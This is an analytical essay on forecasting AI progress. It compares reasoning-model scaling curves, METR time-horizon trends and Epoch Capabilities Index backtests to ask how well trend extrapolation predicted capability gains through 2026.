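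This result gave forecasters reason to be optimistic about longer thinking, but it was misleading about the range of problems longer thinking could help with. It suggested that the benefit is mainly on problems a model can already solve some of the time. A month later, o1 solved most of the AIME, which GPT-4o had mostly failed. Reinforcement learning had changed which problems were within the model's range, and none of these experiments on language models had tested the effect of more reinforcement learning.

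### The o1 curves

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used to answer. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, and in both the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}C$$

The axes had no numbers, but OpenAI later showed a version with relative ones. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used them to compare the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He found that a hundredfold increase in thinking took the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. The same increase in reinforcement learning took it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half the gain. By his rule of thumb, matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as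 much reinforcement learning.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the cost has to grow exponentially to sustain a straight line on a log-x chart, even though the line looks like steady progress. Running o1 on 400 puzzles took ARC Prize 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

The curves added a good deal to the earlier results. The model produced the longer reasoning by itself, without a search program around it or a second model to score the steps. Longer reasoning also used computation much more effectively than repeated attempts. OpenAI's vote over 64 answers had added only about 5 points to o1's score for each tenfold increase in computation, although gains are harder to make near the top of a test. The training curve also showed a second way to use compute, which developers had so far used very little.

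It also gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate, and the trend held for one step, from o1 to o3. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Between the earliest stage of o1's training and the end of o3's, compute grew 10,000-fold and the score on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. That is 15 or 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase, close to the slope of the original chart. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used at the starting point, so outsiders could not work out when further increases would become too expensive.

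### Where the later gains came from

A reasoning model may do better because it reasons better at a given length or because it reasons for longer. The difference matters for forecasts because a developer pays for better training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), tried to separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it was built from. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the older model's answer length. He credited this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

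| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They had measured the effect of training by switching off the newer model's thinking, but its output in that mode was still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this and is the better one.

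The percentages still make the causes look more separate than they are. On the hardest MATH problems, the newer model made use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and it learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Without that training, it probably would not have gained most of the 28 points either. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and depends on a guess about how Anthropic built one of them.

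Another way to separate the causes is to stop models from writing any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) did this on 43 benchmarks ("CoT" is chain of thought). A model's time horizon here is the time that people typically need for a question that the model answers correctly half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best-known measure of this kind, AI agents can reason and act over many steps, and their horizon doubles in months. The tasks differ, so the two trends are not directly comparable, but the gap fits Ord's view that much of the recent progress depends on written reasoning.

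Progress then outpaced the slower trend as well. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. They tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate of two and a half hours on the short-answer tests is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit a curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, they got about 9 minutes. They thought this was probably too low, but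 it is still above the 7 minutes they had expected by 2028.

The plain scores are less ambiguous. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and Astra solved 92%. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 64% and Astra scored 89%. Longer written reasoning can't directly explain these gains because the models wrote none, but a better pretrained model or more reinforcement learning could.

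Snell and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could train a model on the answers it reaches by thinking for longer, so that it later reaches them with less thinking. If developers do this, a gain that Ord's method would assign to longer reasoning in one model becomes a gain from training in the next.

### Forecasts about reasoning training itself

After o1 and o3 came out, forecasters asked how long the new method could keep producing gains. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, and had released the two models four months apart. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that if this growth continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow down too.

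Epoch had estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$, about 170 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in roughly nine months, which leads to early 2026. Josh You cautioned that suitable training problems might run out sooner, or that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after the growth in compute slowed.

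Ord was more pessimistic in November 2025. While reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by less than a tenth. Once the two use the same amount, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, and after that no more gains from reinforcement learning for so little extra compute. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

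Ord's calculation starts from the claim that 100 times as much training is worth 1,000 times as much inference, for which he cites Jones among others. Jones's own rate is 15 times as much inference for each tenfold increase in training, which gives 15 × 15, or 225, for a hundredfold increase. Squaring that, as Ord's rule requires, gives about 50,000 instead of a million, which would still be far too expensive for any company.

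The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) made a similar argument that January in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, calling the gains from thinking time "more of a one-off". He argued that companies had been able to go from no thinking to about a minute, but that the world didn't have enough chips for models to think for ten or a hundred minutes in normal use. He said such considerations had led analysts to expect slower progress, but he doubted the argument himself because AI companies had so far always found something else to scale up when one source of gains ran low.

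The part of You's forecast about compute looks roughly right, though the evidence is thin. In July 2025, only two months after You's article, the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pretraining. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to doing the same. Developers have published no figures for 2026 that would settle whether the forecast was right.

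The slowdown is harder to find. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' scores with the number of tokens they used, grouping models by half-year of release. Newer models scored higher at the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Returns still diminished in every period, with no consistent change in how much each extra token raised scores. Astra's results without written reasoning also suggest that scores have been rising at every length of thinking, which a forecaster who considered only longer thinking would have missed.

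Wiblin's "one-off" claim holds only in a narrow sense. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both increases are much smaller than the thirtyfold jump in reasoning length that came with the first reasoning models. On the o1 curve, 4.6 times as much thinking would still add about 20 points, although in practice some of the capacity goes to new users. Efficiency has also improved, whereas Wiblin had counted only on more and faster chips to make longer thinking affordable. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on one composite test fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the rate varied greatly between score levels.

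The rate at which thinking can substitute for training has barely changed. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14. Both numbers are close to what the earlier studies found, and 14 is almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex. The comparison mixes models from different companies and dates, so the close match is partly luck.

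### Mechanism, size and date

A forecaster in August 2024 had good reason to expect gains from longer thinking time. It had already improved results in a board game, school mathematics and programming contests. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had included gains of this kind, which he called "unhobbling", as a separate part of his forecast.

The size of the gain was also foreseeable, within a wide margin. Epoch AI later estimated that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME. The earlier studies had estimated that a tenfold gain would take 11 to 42 times as much inference, and in Ord's example the reasoning grew up to 30 times as long. A forecaster would have had to guess that developers would choose a factor of around 30 and that customers would accept the wait. Snell and colleagues' results on hard problems would have lowered the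 estimate.

When training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Someone who predicted these scores from training compute alone, ignoring thinking time, would therefore have expected them up to 20 months too late. The error is smaller if the forecast accounts for better algorithms, which also improve performance for a given amount of training compute.

Nobody could have worked out the date of the shift from this research. The trade-off between training compute and thinking time in Hex was public for more than three years before o1, and a reader who expected the jump right away would have been wrong in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Researchers still needed a way to train a language model to make good use of long reasoning. OpenAI had reportedly been working on that since 2023, so its staff could make a much better guess than anyone outside. An outsider's best option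 was a wide interval, with progress following the trend in training compute in the slow case and running up to 20 months ahead of it in the fast case.

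## Time horizons: extending the line from before reasoning models

Extending a trend line doesn't require guessing which training method comes next. The best-known trend line in AI forecasting tracks the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. If growth had continued at its average rate between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the longest horizon in November 2026 would have been about seven and a half hours. It was about 27 hours, which the old line doesn't reach until late 2027. The line was almost exactly right until early 2025, and then fell about a year behind.

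### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted one scale for models as different as GPT-2 and o1. Most benchmarks can't provide one, because questions that challenge o1 are far too hard for GPT-2. They therefore measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person to complete.

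1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven research engineering tasks take about eight hours each. A program scores every attempt.
2. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them, in more than 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours altogether. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR had no usable times, it relied on estimates.
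3. Each AI model attempted the same tasks, with software that let it run commands and edit files. METR now runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, and found the length at which the chance is 50%.
5. They plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

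Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in step 4 as

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is

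$$h_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar fivefold difference between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models, and both horizons were growing at about the same rate. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months after reaching 50%.

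The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt and another third on none.

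The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own software work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon therefore describes what a capable new hire could do in two hours, while an employee who knows the project might do the same work in minutes.

### Three estimates of the growth rate

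Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had few recent models to judge from.

In January 2026 METR published a revised set of 228 tasks, which included 31 that take at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times for different periods, in days:

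| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised figure for the whole period uses their original time horizons. Growth in recent years was already faster on the original tasks. The revision widened the difference by lowering the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. A forecaster who quoted only the doubling time since 2019 would have missed the faster growth, because most of that period came before it.

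Ten months later METR had a further set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between the doubling times that METR had measured in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

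Most of METR's tasks involve software, so these rates may not hold for AI in general. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up on other measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but with very different time horizons.

### Extending the old line

GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR's original estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 5.4 minutes, or roughly five. Going from 2 seconds to 300 takes $\log_2(300/2)\approx7.2$ doublings. There were 49 months between the two releases, so the doubling time was about 6.8 months. Another 44.2 months passed between GPT-4's release and November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their results. At the same rate, the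 horizon on that date would have been

$$5\text{ minutes}\times2^{44.2/6.78}\approx7.6\text{ hours}$$

The measured 27 hours is about 3.5 times as long. The line doesn't reach 27 hours until late November 2027, about 12 months after models did.

The result is sensitive to GPT-4's horizon, which METR later revised to 3.5 minutes:

| GPT-4's horizon | Doubling time | Line in November 2026 | Actual horizon divided by the line | Delay |
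|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 minutes (original tasks) | 6.7 months | 8.9 hours | 3.0 | 11 months |
| 5 minutes (rounded) | 6.8 months | 7.6 hours | 3.5 | 12 months |
| 3.5 minutes (revised tasks) | 7.3 months | 3.9 hours | 7.0 | 20 months |

The forecast also depends on GPT-2's horizon, which METR had to measure with tasks that take people only seconds. With GPT-4's horizon taken as five minutes, a line through the two models would reach 14 hours in November 2026 if GPT-2's true horizon were 1 second, but only 4 hours if it were 4 seconds.

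The line's prediction was too low by a factor of 3.5, but the horizon grew more than 300-fold between GPT-4 and November 2026. The line predicted 6.5 of the 8.3 doublings that took place. It lagged actual progress by 12 to 20 months, which fits the estimate from the research on thinking time that reasoning models might put progress up to 20 months ahead of a forecast that ignored them.

Nobody made this forecast at the time. METR published the trend six months after o1-preview came out, and Kwa and colleagues wrote the shortest tasks specifically to measure models from before 2023. A forecaster in March 2023 had neither the tasks nor the timings, and would have had to pick this measure from many others without knowing that it would later show a steady trend. The backtest can show how far growth departed from its earlier rate, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have known in advance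 which trend to extend.

The line was most accurate soon after the training method changed. For late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives a horizon of 55 minutes, and METR measured about 50. Anyone checking then would have concluded that reasoning models had not changed the trend. The whole shortfall built up over the next 21 months.

The old rate is therefore too slow even when the forecast starts from the 50 minutes measured in early 2025. Doubling every seven months gives a horizon of 6.7 hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the actual 27 hours. Doubling every four months gives 32 hours, which is slightly too long. The horizon actually doubled every 4.2 months on average. To come close, a forecaster in March 2025 needed to take the signs of a speed-up seriously, although they came from only a handful of models.

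The old line will also become less accurate if the current pace continues. Actual horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and the line doubles every 6.8, so the ratio between them grows about threefold each year. By November 2027, the line would be too low by a factor of ten.

The gap may be larger than this, because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January 2026 task set. Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, would raise that to about 54 hours in a year. Either growth over the year was slower than that, or the new tasks give shorter horizons for the same model. The second explanation is plausible because the new tasks are harder. If 54 hours is closer to what the older tasks would have shown, the line from GPT-2 to a five-minute GPT-4 was too low by a factor of seven and about 19 months late.

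### Forecasts from after the shift

When Kwa and colleagues published the trend, they extrapolated it to forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, which they counted as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At the latest rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to one doubling every seven months, it would do so in mid-2028, before the forecast range begins.

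Forecasters who considered the new training method could also expect too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2.3 hours on the tasks METR used at the time.

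Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Extending the 135-day rate from GPT-5's horizon gives 26 hours for November 2026, close to the 27 hours METR found. The match is partly luck, because the tasks changed. Still, extending the recent trend was a much better guide than the argument that more reinforcement learning would produce a sudden jump.

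On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15, and her 80th about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because growth might have sped up.

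By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't put much weight on the exact number. But METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least once. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

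The 27 hours reported in November is very close to her January median and about a quarter of her March guess. But she made the March guess for tasks like those in METR's older set, and 27 hours converts to roughly 54 hours on those tasks. That is about twice her January median, outside her original 15-to-40-hour range, and about half her March figure. The available measurements don't show whether her revision improved the forecast or was an overreaction.

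A simple extrapolation in January would have given a similarly wide range, with forecasts differing almost fivefold depending on how much past data was included. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, METR's doubling time since 2019 gives about 19 hours in November 2026, the one since 2023 about 36 hours, and the one since 2024 about 90. The doubling time since 2024 used the most recent data, but it covered only two years.

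Other forecasters expected the fast growth to end in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing so quickly, which was much the same reason You and Ord gave. The horizon would then go back to doubling every seven months. On this view, the new method had brought a temporary gain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old rate would have, equal to about two extra years of progress. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no return to the old rate by November 2026, though the prediction could still come true in 2027.

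### How reliable the measurements are

METR's January 2026 set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider, with an upper end more than 12 times its lower end. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals more than a year of progress. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

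More tasks would help, but they are expensive, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* concludes that measuring AI gets more expensive as AI improves. The essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work. Timing these attempts alone could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Imprecise horizons for individual models affect the doubling time less, because it is estimated from many models over several years. Changing the tasks can affect it more. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the original tasks, and every 131 days on the revised ones. METR said it had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, and thought their distribution of difficulty was probably slightly different. The new estimate is barely inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, so the choice of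 tasks matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the straight trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve METR assumes, since a new model that solves one more task will then nearly always appear to continue the trend. METR also mostly tests models that it expects to be among the best. But the curve alone can't create a steady doubling time because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, a model's horizon is calculated without using its release date. If developers had taken twice as long to release the same models, the horizons would be the same and the doubling time would be twice as long. The objection is stronger for individual horizons at the top of the range, where a few tasks can move the estimate a lot.

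Nguyen and Fithian do challenge the assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible increasing function $f(\log_2 t)$, the same for all systems. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curves also show that difficulty hardly increases between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

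This affects the backtest because GPT-4's horizon was within the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was just beyond it, so a modest improvement in ability between 2023 and early 2025 could lengthen the horizon a great deal. That may explain the old line's accuracy in February 2025 and some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain the growth from 50 minutes to many hours, because difficulty over that range again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length.

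The human times also contain errors, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, allowed for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts and tasks nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than usual, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

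An error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it doesn't change the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up or down without changing slope. The error does change the date at which the line reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about eight months at the old rate and a little over four at the latest one.

An error that varies with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder, longer tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data needed to check. If it had, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier ones. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and real growth would be faster than the growth METR measured.

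## Composite indices: was there a break in the trend, and when?

METR's time horizons come from one collection of tasks, mostly in software. A composite index combines many benchmarks by different designers, so a single odd test has less influence on the trend. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which o1 scored five points above GPT-4.5. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Extending the earlier rate would have predicted only half of the gain over the next year and a half.

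### One scale for models that took different tests

No single benchmark can compare early models with recent ones, a problem that METR solved by measuring task length. Ho and colleagues instead estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high if the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, because scores then climb quickly once models reach that level of difficulty.

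The formula can compare two models that share no test, as in this invented example. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1 per point, and one model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The formula places that model 20 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 30 points above the easy one. An old model that scored 50% on the easy benchmark is level with that benchmark. A new model that scored 73% on the hard benchmark is 10 points above the hard benchmark, and therefore 40 points ahead of the old model.

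Ho and colleagues estimated all the parameters together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force estimated capability to rise steadily over time.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It also refits the index as results come in, which shifts the other scores a little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one version and 153.1 in a later one.

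A single number can't describe a model completely. Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. But on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

### Eight points a year, then fifteen

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that had the highest score at the time of their release. In the best fit, the lines meet at April 8, 2024, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year.

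| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The evidence that the trend bent, rather than following a single straight line, is good but not overwhelming. Two lines always fit better than one, so Epoch used measures that penalise the extra flexibility. One of them favoured the bend by a factor of 5.7. When Epoch randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, that measure favoured the bend about 80% of the time.

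To see what the change did to a forecast, start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 on June 20, 2024, and extend the old rate to November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That is 1.41 years, so the forecast is

$$130+8.3\times1.41\approx142$$

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The forecast was 142, 12 points too low, and included only half of the 24-point gain. At the old rate, the best score would not have reached 154 until May 2027, almost 18 months after it did. o1 reached 142 in December 2024, 11 months before the old trend would have. Both delays are close to the old time-horizon trend's lag of 12 to 20 months.

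This forecast is also a reconstruction, because the index did not exist in June 2024 and the rate of 8.3 comes from a fit that used later data to locate the break in the trend. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test with a cutoff at the start of September 2024, which they chose because it was the worst possible moment for a straight-line forecast. They described the forecast's shortfall over the next year as slight and attributed it to reasoning models.

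They also made a forecast in October 2025, estimating that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 161 for June 9, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. A linear trend estimated after reasoning models arrived has therefore predicted well so far, but it has been tested for less than a year.

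### Epoch's test of eight curves

A bend is only one way for progress to speed up. The pace might also have been rising gradually all along, in which case no particular event needs explaining. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from MATH, FrontierMath, mock AIME exams and other contest problems;
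- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

In the formulas below, $t$ is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a+bt$ | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | One or two segments | A change of pace on some date |
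| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | A rising pace, with the shape left open |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite capability on a finite date |

More flexible curves almost always fit past data better, so Epoch compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results of models released up to a cutoff, predicted the results of those released in the next six months, and recorded the root mean square error, which penalises large misses heavily. Then it added one more observation to the data and repeated this. The first cutoff for the ECI was June 2024. The main conclusions stayed the same when Epoch prepared the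 data in four different ways, for example by counting only numbered releases from the three largest developers.

The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test clearly shows that progress sped up but does not establish the exact shape of the trend.

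WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on this setting. That would explain the result if the new training method helps mainly with the kinds of tasks developers train on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

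Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines in September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

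If that jump had been the only change, a forecaster who missed it would have stayed nine months behind. But by June 2026 the two trend lines were 18 points apart, and the steeper slope accounted for about three-quarters of that gap. Those who called reasoning a one-off gain therefore missed most of the change.

### What a forecaster could have used at the time

Before September 2024, no one could have used the curve that did best in Epoch's test. It fits a separate line to reasoning models, which requires data on such models, and in June 2024 nobody outside a few companies had seen one. Forecasting with it also requires knowing which future models will be reasoning models.

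The accelerating curves can be fitted without such knowledge, but they would not have helped much either. They turn upward only if the data already do, and the best score had barely moved in the year after GPT-4. A quadratic or exponential curve fitted to those scores is close to a straight line.

A forecaster could instead have watched for a change and reacted quickly. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled its pace. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real break and that the method never misses one. Then only 23% of its alarms are real, since

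$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.38}\approx0.23$$

On the real data, the method found that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024. The threshold for an alarm was a 2-fold speed-up, so the method would not have flagged this one.

The best option was again a wide interval. A forecast that allowed for the pace to double would have given a range of about 142 to 154 for November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro at the top. The usual interval around a straight-line forecast is much narrower because it reflects the scatter of past models and assumes the slope stays the same.

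### Why the bend comes before o1-preview

The fitted break in the trend comes five months before the release of o1-preview, and its 90% interval ends on August 19, more than three weeks before the release.

Much of this comes from the shape that Epoch fitted. Its two segments have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump, and the line can reach the higher level of the reasoning models only by steepening early. A real jump in September 2024 can therefore produce a fitted bend that spring. The separate lines from September 2026 show how large the effect can be. They are 4.7 points apart on September 12, 2024, and the gap shrinks by 7.8 points a year going back in time, so they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

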